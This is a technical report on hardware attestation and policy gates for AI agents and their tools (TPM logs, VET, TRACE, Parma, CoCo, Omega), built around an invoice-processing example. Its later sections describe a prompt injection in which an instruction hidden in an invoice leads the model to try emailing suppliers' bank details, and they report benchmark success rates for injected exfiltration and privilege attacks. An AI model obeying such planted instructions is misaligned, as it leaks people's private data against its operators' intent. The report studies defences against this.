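In the invoice run, the data service might check the agent at 09:00 and receive a request for more bank details at 09:20. Under the first requirement, the service could ask for new evidence before releasing the details, and that evidence could cover the tools the agent has started using since 09:00.

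Binding the evidence to the connection prevents a relay attack. Without it, a compromised machine could forward the data service's nonce to a genuine machine and present that machine's evidence as its own. The signature and nonce would be correct, but the bank details would go to the compromised machine. Mihalcea calls this binding paramount for all the uses in the draft, and cites a serious vulnerability reported in 2026 as an example of what can happen without it.

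Jiang and Wang's draft describes a need but does not define a protocol. It expired on 17 May 2026, but Mihalcea's July 2026 draft for the IETF working group on attestation over secure connections cites it and restates both requirements. Mihalcea's examples of high-impact operations include starting a payment and changing a configuration. Mihalcea describes the agent's state as enabled capabilities, policy settings and permissions, where Jiang and Wang named models, tools and policies. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page lists a newer version of Mihalcea's draft, dated 15 September 2026, as the group's only active draft.

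Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026) propose a way to meet the requirements in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*. Exported authenticators are an existing TLS feature that lets either side prove its identity again after the handshake. The proposal adds evidence or attestation results to that proof, so the data service could ask for them without opening a new connection. The TLS feature leaves each application protocol to define how the two sides send these requests. A companion draft on the IETF site covers this, but neither draft is a standard.

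### What caching saves and gives up

Caching means reusing a stored attestation result. Ding and colleagues ran the same tests with and without a cache. The cache cut calls to the verifier from 210 to 27. For 95% of normal requests, the response took at most 21.84 milliseconds with the cache and 23.45 without it. The time saved was small because the verifier was simulated and ran locally. Both versions blocked all the attacks, since the gate still rejected results that were too old.

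The choice of age limit matters much more. Ding and colleagues also tested attackers who changed the program between the check and the call:

| Maximum age of the result | Changes blocked |
|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 100% |
| 500 milliseconds | 60% |
| 5 seconds | 0% |

These percentages show that an attacker who changes the program within the age limit can get past the check. They don't predict how often a real attack would succeed, because they depend on how quickly the simulated attackers acted.

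A limit of 50 milliseconds would be hard to combine with caching in the invoice run, because the agent waits for the model between calls. In one of Omega's tests, a model request took about 1.67 seconds. If the invoice agent's model is similarly slow and requests one tool at a time, every cached result will be too old by the next call, even with a limit of 500 milliseconds. Two or three consecutive calls to one tool could share a result under a 5-second limit, but that limit blocked none of the changes in the test.

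Each new check also takes longer on real hardware. If attesting a tool's server took 8.3 seconds, as it does for Omega's platform, getting fresh evidence for all 12 calls would add about 100 seconds. Checking each of the four tools once would add about 33 seconds, but the company would then have to accept results that might be several minutes old. These figures are rough, because attesting a server without a GPU would probably be faster.

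The company can use different limits for different tools. Ding and colleagues sort calls by risk. Low-risk calls can go ahead with ordinary authorisation if both sides allow it, medium-risk calls can reuse a recent result, and high-risk calls need a fresher result and a shorter or single-use lease. If the risk is unclear, the system may move a call only to a stricter class. The invoice agent could reuse a result for the currency converter and ask for new evidence each time it calls the bank-account checker.

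Omega instead caches the measurements of the model and agent code in protected memory and reuses them for later requests. The report for the twelfth call would have a new nonce but an old hash of the model. This is reasonable if nobody can change the model once Omega has loaded it, which depends on the isolation that the prototype lacked. Omega also doesn't defend against someone compromising a component after it has been measured. A remote tool needs a stricter limit on this reuse because its operator can replace the program at any time.

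### Changes between check and use

Even without a cache, some time passes between measuring a program and using its answer, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Mihalcea writes that frequent attestation may narrow the gap but cannot entirely eliminate the risk. Ideally, the evidence would show that any change follows a policy the other party accepts, but Mihalcea knows of no current system that guarantees this.

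BIND narrowed the gap by measuring the code immediately before it ran and protecting it while it ran. The operator of the bank-account checker could do something similar by loading the program into a TEE, preventing changes to it, and configuring the gate to accept calls only for that copy. The company would then know which code had handled the account number.

The company would know less about the data behind the answer. The bank-account checker might look up the account in a bank's register on another server, and that register could change or return false information while the tool's measurement stayed the same. In Ding and colleagues' design, a lease can restrict which other services a tool may use, but only for services that the provider has declared or whose traffic passes through a point it controls. To attest the register too, the company would need evidence from the bank.

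## Recording which components a run used

Even if the agent program checks every tool before using it, the data service has received only the measurement from 09:00. It needs a record of the run to identify the four tools and two sub-agents that processed its invoices. An ordinary log file isn't enough, because anyone who controls the disk can delete a line from it.

### The extend operation

Many servers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with protected registers that hold measurements. Software can read these registers but can't set them to a value of its choice. It can only extend them. To extend a register, the chip joins the old value to a new measurement, hashes the two together and stores the result in place of the old value:

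new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ measurement).

The register stays the same size however many measurements the chip adds. The software also logs the measurements in order. This log can be stored on an ordinary disk, because someone who edits it later can't change the register to match.

Suppose the agent program extends a register before it uses each tool, and its first three choices are the text extractor (measurement 14), the purchase-order lookup (52) and the bank-account checker (37). SHA-256 values are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0 and holds 19 after the third choice.

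The verifier now sends a nonce, and the TPM returns a quote, which is a signed statement of the register's value and the nonce. The verifier replays the log by starting from 0 and applying the same rule to each entry:

| Log that the verifier receives | Replay | Matches the quoted value of 19? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: 14, 52, 37 | 0 → 14 → 94 → 19 | Yes |
| Lookup removed: 14, 37 | 0 → 14 → 79 | No |
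| Last two entries swapped: 14, 37, 52 | 0 → 14 → 79 → 89 | No |

With the toy rule, a forger could easily find another log that ends in 19, but nobody has a practical way to do this for SHA-256.

If someone removes only the last entry, the replay ends at 94 and the check also fails. An attacker could save a quote from before the third call, when the register held 94, and present it with the shortened log. But that quote would contain an old nonce, so the verifier would reject it.

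A computer usually loads the same components in the same order each time it starts, so a verifier can compare the final register value with one reference value. An agent is less predictable. Even if the invoice agent always made the same 12 calls, it could make them in 83,160 orders (treating calls to the same tool as interchangeable), each giving a different final value. The verifier therefore uses the register only to confirm that the log is intact, then compares each log entry with the versions the company accepts.

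### Measuring a component before it runs

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) works this way for ordinary programs. It hashes a program file before the program runs, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register. IMA descends from an earlier design by Sailer and colleagues, according to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026).

The order matters because a malicious program that ran before being measured could interfere with the measurement. If the measurement comes first, the program's hash is already in the register when the program starts, and the program can't remove it.

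An agent program can do the same for a local tool such as the currency converter. It has no file to hash for a remote tool, so the log entry might contain only the tool's name, its address and a hash of its definition. If the tool's server can attest, the entry can also include the measurement from the server's attestation result.

### VET's proof of a whole run

A log of this kind requires trusted hardware on the machine that runs the agent. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach et al., 2025) proposes a way to check a run even if the agent's host is dishonest and has no such hardware. The proposal is motivated partly by the fact that some developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

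VET treats an agent as a language model, called the core, and a fixed set of authorised tools. A run produces a trace that lists, for each step, the model's output, the tools it requested, and the tools' inputs and results. Each component has its own method of proof. An Agent Identity Document lists the components and the information needed to check each one's proofs. The hash of this document is the agent's identifier.

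The verifier checks each proof, and then checks that the steps fit together. Suppose the model outputs a call to the bank-account checker with one account number, but the host sends the tool a different one. Both proofs are valid, because the model did produce that call and the tool did produce its answer. The verifier still rejects the trace, because the tool's input doesn't match the model's call.

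Grigor and colleagues prove that this composition is sound if the proof method for each component is sound. The guarantee holds only against attackers that every one of the methods can withstand:

attackers covered = (covered for the core) ∩ (covered for tool 1) ∩ … ∩ (covered for tool n).

One weak method therefore weakens the proof of the whole trace. The number of steps matters much less. Excluding sub-agents, the invoice run has 12 tool calls and 13 model replies if the model requests one tool at a time and then gives a final answer. If an attacker can forge the proof of each of these 25 steps with probability at most p, the chance of forging at least one is at most 25p, which is negligible if p is negligible.

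Like Zhou's manifest, the Agent Identity Document would list all 40 tools and stay the same whichever four the model picked. The trace would show which four it picked. But if the agent found a new tool in a public registry during the run, the document would have no entry for the verifier to check that tool's proof against. Adding an entry would create a new document with a new identifier.

### Proofs for remote services

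Most deployed agents call models and tools that other companies run, and those companies are unlikely to change their systems to produce proofs. Grigor and colleagues use two methods that require no changes to the remote service.

In a Web Proof, the agent's host opens an encrypted connection to the service with a third party called a notary. The two share the cryptographic work, so neither can complete the connection alone, but only the host can read the messages. When the connection closes, the notary signs a commitment to the messages. The host can then show a verifier selected parts of them and hide others, such as the password for the service.

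A TEE proxy is simpler. It sits between the host and the service, relays all messages between them, and attests to what it relayed. It handles the messages in readable form, so their secrecy depends on the TEE's hardware. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend proxies for public data and Web Proofs for secrets. Their demonstration, a trading agent called VeriTrade, uses a proxy for market prices and a Web Proof for the model. The invoice agent could likewise use a proxy for exchange rates and Web Proofs for bank-account numbers.

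VET assumes that each external service behaves as specified, so neither a Web Proof nor a TEE proxy would show whether the operator was running an accepted version of the bank-account checker.

A dishonest host could still run the agent three times and reveal only the result it prefers, or present proofs from an old run, because VET doesn't yet guarantee freshness. The current design covers only one core that calls tools in sequence, so it excludes agents that work in parallel or in a hierarchy.

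### What VET's proofs cost

Grigor and colleagues timed requests of 500 bytes with replies of about 1 kilobyte. These are the average times per message, in seconds:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
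| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Web Proofs get slower during a run because the host resends the whole conversation with each request, and the overhead depends on how much data goes through the shared connection. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below three times a direct call, but by the 32nd message it was higher than that for four of the five models. The average over a session was lower. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 32 messages took 136 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as 32 direct calls.

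If the delay grows steadily between the first message and the 32nd, the 13 model replies in the invoice run would take about 42 seconds, compared with 23 for direct calls. The real figure would probably be higher, because an invoice with its extracted text is longer than the test messages. Size could also be a hard limit, because the notaries in the tests accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session. Summarising older parts of the conversation would reduce both the delay and the amount of data sent.

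The verifier also has to trust the notary, since anyone who obtained its signing key could forge proofs. Running the notary inside a TEE reduces this risk, but it made the 32-message session about 12% slower.

Cryptographic proofs of the model's own computation would remove the need to trust the model's provider, but they are far too slow for a large model. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per output for a network with only 61,000 parameters.

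### Sokolov's signed action records

It takes less work to have the agent's runtime, the software that runs the agent, write its own record. Sokolov calls such a record an action evidence package. It is a signed statement of what the agent did, who authorised it and the outcome, and it can include the tool calls.

On its own, a signed record is a self-report. If someone replaces the invoice agent with a modified program that skips the bank-account check but still has access to the signing key, that program can sign a record stating that the check took place. The signature will be valid, but it only shows which key signed the record, not which program used the key.

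Sokolov proposes binding the record to hardware evidence. When the agent completes an action, the runtime hashes the outcome. The TPM then signs a quote that covers this hash, a new nonce from the verifier and the current register values. If the registers contain measurements of the runtime and the model, the verifier can tell which software was on the machine that the record came from. Moving the quote to a different outcome invalidates it.

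Sokolov tested the binding on a software emulation of a TPM, with these results:

- A correct record with a new nonce passed.
- A changed model measurement produced a mismatch with the reference value.
- An old quote failed when the verifier had sent a new nonce.
- A false outcome failed when someone attached it to a genuine quote.

The test shows that the steps work together, but it gives no evidence of hardware security because it ran on an emulator. The action record was synthetic, and the model measurement was a placeholder label for the hash of a real model. Sokolov acknowledges that the mechanism is not new, since Intel's SGX already lets a program include its own data in a hardware report. The contribution is applying it to records of agents' actions.

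Sokolov's IETF draft *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (31 August 2026) turns the proposal into a set of fields, including hashes of the authority for the action, the action itself, its outcome and the matching hardware evidence. An optional field contains the previous record's hash, which links the records in a chain. According to the draft, the chain alone doesn't prevent someone from dropping the newest records and presenting the rest as complete.

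In the draft's example, a person allows an agent to pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. A company that receives the record checks that the supplier and amount are within these limits, that the hashes match the action and outcome it observed, that nobody has used the action's identifier before, and that the hardware evidence still applies. Sokolov also tried the hardware part on an existing open-source verifier, which detected a changed register value and a forged quote. But the verifier didn't compare nonces, so this second test doesn't show whether it would catch an old quote.

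Binding improves a self-report but doesn't make it an independent observation. A reviewed program on genuine hardware might record that a payment succeeded because the bank's server returned a success message, even if the bank never moved the money. An auditor can't always check the run by repeating it, because a model that picks its words partly at random may give a different output for the same input.

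### The TRACE record format

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for hardware-backed records of agent runs. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed the format to the foundation, which would provide vendor-neutral governance.

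Version 0.1 builds each record as an Entity Attestation Token. The project's page in the Python package index, PyPI's *TRACE* (2026), contains a sample record with these fields among others:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `model` | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| `policy` | Hash of the policy files, their version and whether the system enforces them |
| `tool_transcript` | Hash of the record of tool calls, and the number of calls |
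| `runtime` | Type of TEE and its measurement |
| `cnf` | Public key for checking the signature on the record |

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says that a record shows which tools ran. In the sample record, however, the tool field contains only a hash and a count. For the invoice run, it would contain one hash and the number 12. The data service would need the transcript itself to find out which four tools the agent had used. It could then hash the transcript to confirm that nobody had changed it.

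The sample also includes a weights hash for a Claude model. For a model behind an API, the provider would have to supply this hash.

According to PyPI's *cMCP* (2026), the documentation for OPAQUE's reference implementation of Confidential MCP, the hardware report covers a platform measurement and a hash of the policy files, both taken at start-up. A key that never leaves the TEE later signs the finished record, including a summary of the call log. Because the hardware does not sign each tool call separately, the verifier has to compare the measurement in `runtime` with a reviewed version of the program that writes the log.

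Before relying on a record, a reader must check the enforcement mode in `policy`, because in advisory mode the implementation logs calls that break the policy but doesn't block them. The reader must also check `runtime`, because the implementation can run without a TEE for testing. By default, the implementation accepts its own hardware attestation for 24 hours, so the evidence behind a run could date from the previous day.

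According to Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that wide use of TRACE would make it possible to limit what agents do and prove afterwards what they did. Siddique describes a narrower scope for the current version, in which a record covers the calls that pass through the gate, the decision on each call and the policy in force. The record doesn't cover the program on the tool's server or show that the policy was good. Siddique also notes that researchers have extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX machines with equipment that cost less than $1,000. This attack needs physical access, but someone who obtained such a key could sign false hardware evidence.

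### Using a record after the run

Suppose the company learns on Friday that version 3 of the bank-account checker has been reporting false matches since Monday. If the company's records include tool versions, it can find the runs that used version 3 and recheck only the suppliers in those runs. Otherwise, it would have to recheck every supplier from that week.

By Friday, though, the agent has already used the faulty tool. The company can limit the damage by holding each payment until a verifier has checked the record of the run, but this helps only if someone already knows that the version is bad. Holding payments also can't recover account numbers that the agent has sent to a malicious server. Preventing the call requires checking the agent's choice before the tool runs.

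A record can also omit a component with no sign that anything is missing. If one of the 40 tools runs scripts that the model writes, a script could contact a web service directly. The log would then have an entry for the script tool but none for the web service, and the replay would still match the register because nobody removed an entry. The same happens if a remote tool passes the data to another service, or if a sub-agent calls tools through a program that doesn't write to the log.

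The company can close some of these paths by blocking network connections that bypass the logging program. The measurement then also has to cover the network settings, or the server's operator could change them unnoticed.

An auditor can also compare the agent's record with records from the services it used, as Sokolov's draft suggests. If the bank-account checker's operator counted three calls and the agent's log contains two, the log is missing one call. This comparison works only if the auditor knows which operators to ask and those operators keep honest records.

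## How confidential containers attest a policy in place of a component list

Cloud computing had a version of this problem before AI agents did. Customers often deliver their software in containers, packages that hold a program and the files it needs, and the cloud provider loads each container when it is due to run. A customer who wants to keep data secret from the provider therefore has to attest a machine whose contents the provider will keep changing. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) presents a design that attests the rules for what the machine may load. Microsoft built the design and uses it to run confidential containers on Azure Container Instances.

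### Who loads the containers

Suppose the company runs the invoice agent and the currency converter as two containers on its rented server, both in one virtual machine inside a TEE. A program in that virtual machine, called the guest agent, loads the containers. (It is ordinary software and has no language model.) A program on the host, outside the virtual machine, sends the guest agent requests that specify which files to load and which commands to run. This program is called the container shim.

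Johnson and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the host's operating system, the network and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). The attacker can't read the virtual machine's memory, but can ask the guest agent to load a container that copies data out. The attacker can also swap files inside a legitimate container, change its settings or request debugging output. Johnson and colleagues assume the processor and its firmware can be trusted, and their design doesn't cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

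Moving the shim into the virtual machine would take these powers away from the host, but the provider could no longer manage the containers automatically. TCX, a 2022 design by Brasser and colleagues, accepts commands only through a secure channel from the containers' owner. Johnson and colleagues object that this design doesn't suit a service in which the provider has to issue the commands. The design also leaves the owner's customers without evidence of what the owner has run or will run.

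### Why a fresh report comes too late

Without a policy, the hardware report would cover the operating system, the guest agent and the software that runs containers. It would not cover the containers that the host loads afterwards. The attack that worries Johnson and colleagues could go like this:

- At 09:00, the host loads the two containers that the company expects.
- At 09:01, the data service checks the report and releases the invoices.
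- At 09:05, the host loads a third container, which lets an outside attacker run code in the virtual machine and copy the invoices.

The guest could add a list of loaded containers to the 09:01 report. The list would be correct, but it would omit the third container, which arrives four minutes later. A report at 09:06 would list that container, but by then the attacker might already have the invoices.

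This argument applies to secrets already in the machine. Fresh evidence can still protect secrets the data service has not yet released, which is why Jiang and Wang ask for it before each high-impact operation. To protect the invoices after 09:01, the company needs a limit on what the host can do next, and the data service needs evidence of that limit before it releases anything.

### Parma's execution policy

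In Parma, this limit is an execution policy, a file of rules that the tenant (the provider's customer, here the company) writes in a language called Rego. In the invoice run it would work as follows:

1. The company lists the containers it permits. For each one, it specifies hashes of the files, the start command and the permitted settings.
2. The company hashes the policy and gives the result to the data service as a reference value.
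3. When the virtual machine launches, the host puts the policy's hash into a field of the hardware report called host data. Nobody can change this field afterwards.
4. The host passes the policy itself into the virtual machine, where software hashes it again and compares the result with host data.
5. The data service checks that a genuine AMD processor signed the report, that the virtual machine's measurement is the expected one, and that host data matches the reference value. It then releases the invoices.
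6. The guest agent consults the policy before each of 17 kinds of action, which include mounting files (making them available to programs), starting a container and running a command.

At 09:05, the host sends the guest agent a request to mount the third container's files. Container files come in stacked layers, and the guest agent compares each layer's hash with those in the policy. It finds no match and rejects the request.

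The layers stay on a disk that the host controls, so the host could try to alter one after the guest agent has accepted it. Parma guards against this with dm-verity, a Linux feature that hashes each block of a disk and combines the hashes in a tree with a single root hash, which the policy lists. Linux checks each block against the tree when a program reads it, so reading an altered block causes an error. The guest agent also checks the order of the layers, because a file in an upper layer hides a file with the same name in a lower one.

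Although the company distrusts the host, it can let the host supply the policy's hash because substituting a weaker policy would be detectable. If the host supplies the weaker policy's hash, the data service receives the wrong hash and withholds the invoices. If the host supplies the correct hash but passes in a weaker policy, the comparison inside the virtual machine fails. The host could also install a guest agent that skips the comparison, but this would change the virtual machine's measurement.

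AMD's specification gives the lengths of the three report fields that Parma uses:

| Field | Length | Who supplies it | Contents in Parma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 384 bits | The processor, at launch | Hash that covers the operating system and guest agent |
| Host data | 256 bits | The hypervisor, at launch | Hash of the execution policy |
| Report data | 512 bits | The guest, with each request | Hash of a public key for communicating with the guest |

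Johnson and colleagues give SHA-512 as an example of a hash function for the policy, but its 512-bit output is too long for host data unless it is shortened. Parma's published code uses SHA-256, according to pkg.go.dev's *Security Policy* (2023), and that output fits exactly. The mistake seems confined to the example, with no effect on the security of the design.

### The inductive argument

The report describes the machine at launch, but the data service relies on it for as long as the machine holds the invoices. Johnson and colleagues justify this by induction. If a property holds at the start and every step preserves it, then it holds after any number of steps. Call a state of the machine acceptable if the host can neither read the protected data nor alter it undetected. The argument is then:

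If the launch state is acceptable, the policy permits every change that occurs, and every permitted change from an acceptable state leads to an acceptable state, then every later state is acceptable.

In the invoice run, the virtual machine starts with neither container loaded. The host mounts the agent's layers and starts the agent, then does the same for the converter, and the guest agent checks each request. The data service doesn't have to predict this sequence, because any other sequence of permitted steps would also end in an acceptable state. The argument is therefore useful when nobody can list a machine's contents in advance.

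The tradeoff is that the data service gets less information about what happened. The report would be the same even if the host never started the converter, just as the hash of Zhou's 40-tool manifest is the same whichever tools the agent calls.

Johnson and colleagues call the argument an inductive proof, but it is only one paragraph long, and they didn't check it by machine, whereas Bodea and colleagues did check Omega's protocol that way. To support the claim that permitted steps are safe, they say they designed the enforcement points (the checks before each action) carefully. The argument is convincing if its premises hold, but each of them can fail.

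Whether the launch state is acceptable depends on the processor, its firmware, the secrecy of its attestation key, and the software in the virtual machine, which includes a full Linux system. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that much of this code isn't needed to run containers, and a flaw in any of it would be present from launch. In *Confidential Container Groups* (2024), Johnson, Volos and colleagues point out that the protection is worthwhile only if the tenant and its users verify the attestation report and find the policy acceptable.

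**Every change is a step that the policy permits.** The guest agent checks requests from the host, but not what a program does once running, such as downloading and running a script. A program that broke out of its container could also tamper with the guest agent.

The host can also change the machine's state without a request by restoring old data on the disk. Parma encrypts the disk space that containers write to and detects altered blocks, but an older copy of a block still passes its integrity check. Suppose the agent marks a supplier's account as suspicious and saves this to disk. The host could restore the earlier block, and the mark would disappear. Johnson and colleagues say a hash tree could prevent this but would greatly reduce speed, because each write would require updates all the way up to the root.

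**Every permitted step leads to an acceptable state.** This fails if the company permits a container that is malicious or has a serious bug. Parma "cannot protect the tenant from itself," according to the 2024 article. The published code has an `allow_all` setting that permits every action. A machine with this setting would still produce a genuine report, so data would be released unless the verifier rejected the policy's hash.

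Some steps are safe alone but unsafe in combination. For example, mounting a permitted layer may be harmless unless the host mounts it over files already in use. Parma's policy can record earlier steps, and it uses this record to refuse a second mount at the same location.

### What Parma's checks cost

Johnson and colleagues ran four workloads as ordinary containers, in an AMD TEE without a policy, and in the same TEE with Parma. Almost all of the slowdown came from the TEE. The table shows the results for redis, an in-memory database, and SPEC2017, a standard set of computing tasks. Higher numbers are better.

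| Workload | Ordinary container | TEE only | TEE with Parma |
|---|---|---|---|
| redis (thousands of requests per second) | 68 | 56 | 55 |
| SPEC2017 (overall score) | 8.43 | 7.33 | 7.30 |

For redis, the difference Parma made was roughly the same as the reported uncertainty of about 1,100 requests per second. In SPEC2017, the TEE slowed individual programs by between 1% and 38%, and programs that accessed memory or disk heavily slowed the most. Nvidia's Triton, a server for running machine learning models, was 26% slower in the TEE, and Parma added about 1%. For the nginx web server, Parma increased response times by less than 1%.

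These results are good evidence that a policy adds little overhead while a program is running. They are weaker evidence about the overhead of loading new components, because the guest agent consults the policy when the host makes a request, and the benchmarks measured programs that had already started. A workload that keeps starting containers would trigger more checks, and Johnson and colleagues don't report how long one check takes.

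The tool that writes the policy can also be slow, according to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, because it has to download every layer of every container, convert it to a disk format and calculate its root hash. This happens before deployment, so it doesn't delay the running service.

### Containers added to a running pod

Confidential Containers (CoCo) is a separate open-source project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). It works with Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines and groups them into units called pods. Kubernetes can add, change or remove containers in a pod while the pod is running. CoCo runs each pod in a confidential virtual machine, where a program called the Kata agent carries out requests from the host, much as Parma's guest agent does.

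Kulke, in *Policing a Sandbox*, a post for the project, explains why the contents of a pod are hard to predict. Starting even a simple web server takes a series of calls to the Kata agent, and Kubernetes may modify the pod's definition before launch, for instance by adding environment variables (settings that programs read when they start). Kulke considers three ways to deal with this:

- Restrict Kubernetes to a predictable set of operations. This would take a lot of work, because Kubernetes has a large interface and there are many ways to modify a pod.
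- Log every call in hardware registers, so that a verifier can replay the log before releasing a secret. Some TEEs have no suitable registers, and the verifier can't predict the details that Kubernetes fills in.
- Have the Kata agent check every call against a policy. The policy can insist on an exact container image and still accept harmless variation in the environment variables.

CoCo uses a policy instead of a log. The log would also run into the problem that Johnson and colleagues identified, because a verifier that replays it at 09:01 gets no information about a container that arrives at 09:05. With a policy, the Kata agent checks the new container's image when the request comes in and refuses the container if its image isn't listed. The agent doesn't need to contact the verifier, since the policy hasn't changed.

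Kulke demonstrates this with a short policy that permits two images and three commands. The policy lists the web server's image with its SHA-256 hash. Kulke successfully ran `whoami`, one of the permitted commands, in the running container. The Kata agent blocked `ls`, a harmless command that lists files, because it wasn't on the list.

The policy reaches the virtual machine in a configuration file called Init-Data, which also holds the addresses and certificates of the attestation services. CoCo ties the file's hash to the hardware report through host data or a similar field, or by extending a register. Kulke warns against keeping the only record of the hash in the virtual machine's ordinary memory. People regularly find new ways for programs to escape from containers, and an escaped program could change the record to get secrets that the real policy would deny it.

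*Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, a talk by Kulke (2025), described CoCo's policies as stateless, meaning that the Kata agent judges each call without regard to earlier ones. Work on policies that remember earlier calls was then under way. Suppose the company adds a container that blocks unwanted network connections and must run before the invoice agent. Under a stateless policy, the host could skip this container and start the agent. Every call would comply with the policy, but the agent would run without the network restrictions.

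Edgeless Systems lists blind spots in the policy checking of Contrast, its software for confidential containers on Kubernetes. The host can start containers in any order, leave containers out, or omit environment variables. Contrast also doesn't check the integrity of volumes (attached storage) other than a container's main one, so the host may be able to change configuration files that a program reads from those volumes.

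The Kata agent's developers also serve users who don't need confidential computing. Kulke notes that they could accidentally create a new attack route when they change the interface, so CoCo's policy writers have to follow their work closely. He considers a policy viable but "maybe not fully adequate."

Default settings can undo the protection. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, in its confidential containers documentation, tells customers not to use the permissive default policy in production. At a minimum, they must disable requests to run commands in a container, because a cluster administrator could use such commands to read sensitive data. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers CoCo infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) describes a tool that automates much of the deployment, but the application's owner still has to verify the images and the policy through attestation.

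### An allowlist inside the machine

A policy that lists exact hashes is an allowlist, and the guest agent enforces it inside the machine. The data service has to recognise only the policy's hash, however many containers the policy permits. Someone at the company still has to choose the policy's container hashes and update them when the software changes.

Suppose the currency converter's developers fix a security flaw. The new version has a different layer hash, so the company must add that hash to the policy, which changes the policy's own hash. If three services release data to this virtual machine, all three must accept the new policy hash. The company also has to launch a new virtual machine, because nobody can change host data in the old one.

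Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They argue that users in many cases want a fixed policy, but that some may prefer looser rules. They leave to future research how to loosen the rules without losing the inductive proof. The verifier can also end up with its own list, as in Kulke's demonstration, where the attestation service accepted two values for the register that held the Init-Data hash. The lists inside policies grow as a company accepts more containers and versions, and Kulke reports that policies for complex pods can already exceed the space Kubernetes provides for them. Parma's code can also accept additions from a named signer, which spares the company some updates but requires it to trust that signer.

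## Attesting the policy that limits an agent's choices

Parma's guest agent checks which containers the host may load. The invoice agent needs a different check, because a language model makes its choices and most of its tools run on other machines. A gate between the model and the tools can compare each call with the selection policy before passing it on. If the evidence covers the gate and the policy, the data service can learn at 09:00 which calls the agent cannot make for the rest of the run.

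### Conditions for a binding policy

The data service can rely on the policy only if four conditions hold:

1. The evidence covers both the gate and the policy. The policy's hash alone doesn't show that the program reading the policy obeys it, and the gate's hash alone doesn't show which rules the gate has loaded.
2. Every call goes through the gate. An agent with its own network connection could call a tool directly, and the policy would never apply.
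3. The agent can't change the gate or the policy. This matters most for agents that run scripts, because a script could rewrite any policy file it can reach.
4. The gate identifies a component before the agent uses it. A rule that permits the bank-account checker is of little use if the call can end up somewhere else.

A gate that runs as ordinary software can easily fail these conditions. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the documentation for a gate that can run inside a TEE, describes three ways this can happen. An administrator can swap the policy file after someone has approved it, a compromised library can turn a refusal into an approval in memory, and anyone with the signing key can write a false log afterwards.

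A gate can misidentify a server or tool even when its rules are sound. A post from the Agentic AI Foundation describes a since-fixed fault in the agentgateway program, which could check a call against one server's policy and then send it to another server over an existing connection. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for such gates, has a section on detecting changes to a tool's schema, but that check, like a pinned definition, would miss new code behind an unchanged schema.

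Parma's inductive argument also applies to tool calls if all four conditions hold and the data service accepts every call that the policy permits.

### A policy for the invoice run

Omega, the system that runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, has a policy language for calls to tools over MCP and messages to other agents over A2A. The company could use it to write this rule:

```
p :- ( endpointIs("bank-checker")
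       ∧ functionIs("check_account")
       ∧ strRegexMatch(argVal("account"), "^[A-Z0-9]{15,34}$")
       ∧ le(numCalls("check_account"), 2) )
   ∨ ( endpointIs("currency-converter")
       ∧ functionIs("convert") )
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The rule permits two account checks, each with an account number of 15 to 34 capital letters and digits, and any number of currency conversions. The complete policy would need similar lines for the text extractor, the purchase-order lookup and the two sub-agents. Omega refuses any tool that isn't in the policy.

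Suppose the model sends a message calling the account check with the number CH9300762011623852957. The gate reads the server, function and argument from the message. The server and function match the first part of the rule, the number has 21 permitted characters, and this is the second check of the run, so the gate forwards the call.

Suppose the catalogue includes an email tool, and a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice to email the other suppliers' bank details to an outside address. The model follows the instruction and requests the email tool. Neither part of the rule mentions that tool, so the gate blocks the call and returns an error to the agent. The model can then go back to checking invoices.

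As Bodea and colleagues describe, Omega translates the policy into Rego, the language that Parma also uses. Open Policy Agent, an existing program, then evaluates each call in the orchestrator, outside the agent. Agents can't bypass this check because they have no direct network access. The company still has to trust the translation, because a fault there could produce rules that differ from the ones it wrote.

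The language is weaker at identifying tools. A rule can specify a server, a function or a capability that the server advertises, but it can't require a particular measurement. The policy above would therefore permit any version of the bank-account checker, including a malicious replacement at the same address. To tell these versions apart, the gate would also need evidence from the tool, as in the leases that Ding and colleagues propose.

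### Omega's tests with hidden instructions

Bodea and colleagues tested the gate with MCPSecBench, a published benchmark of attacks on MCP systems. They wrote their own attacks for it, of five kinds, each with 20 user requests and a malicious instruction placed in the model's context. The model was GPT OSS 120B, and the results are averages over ten runs:

| Attack | Success without a policy | Success with a policy |
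|---|---|---|
| Send private data to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeat a purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Read a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Use a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% |
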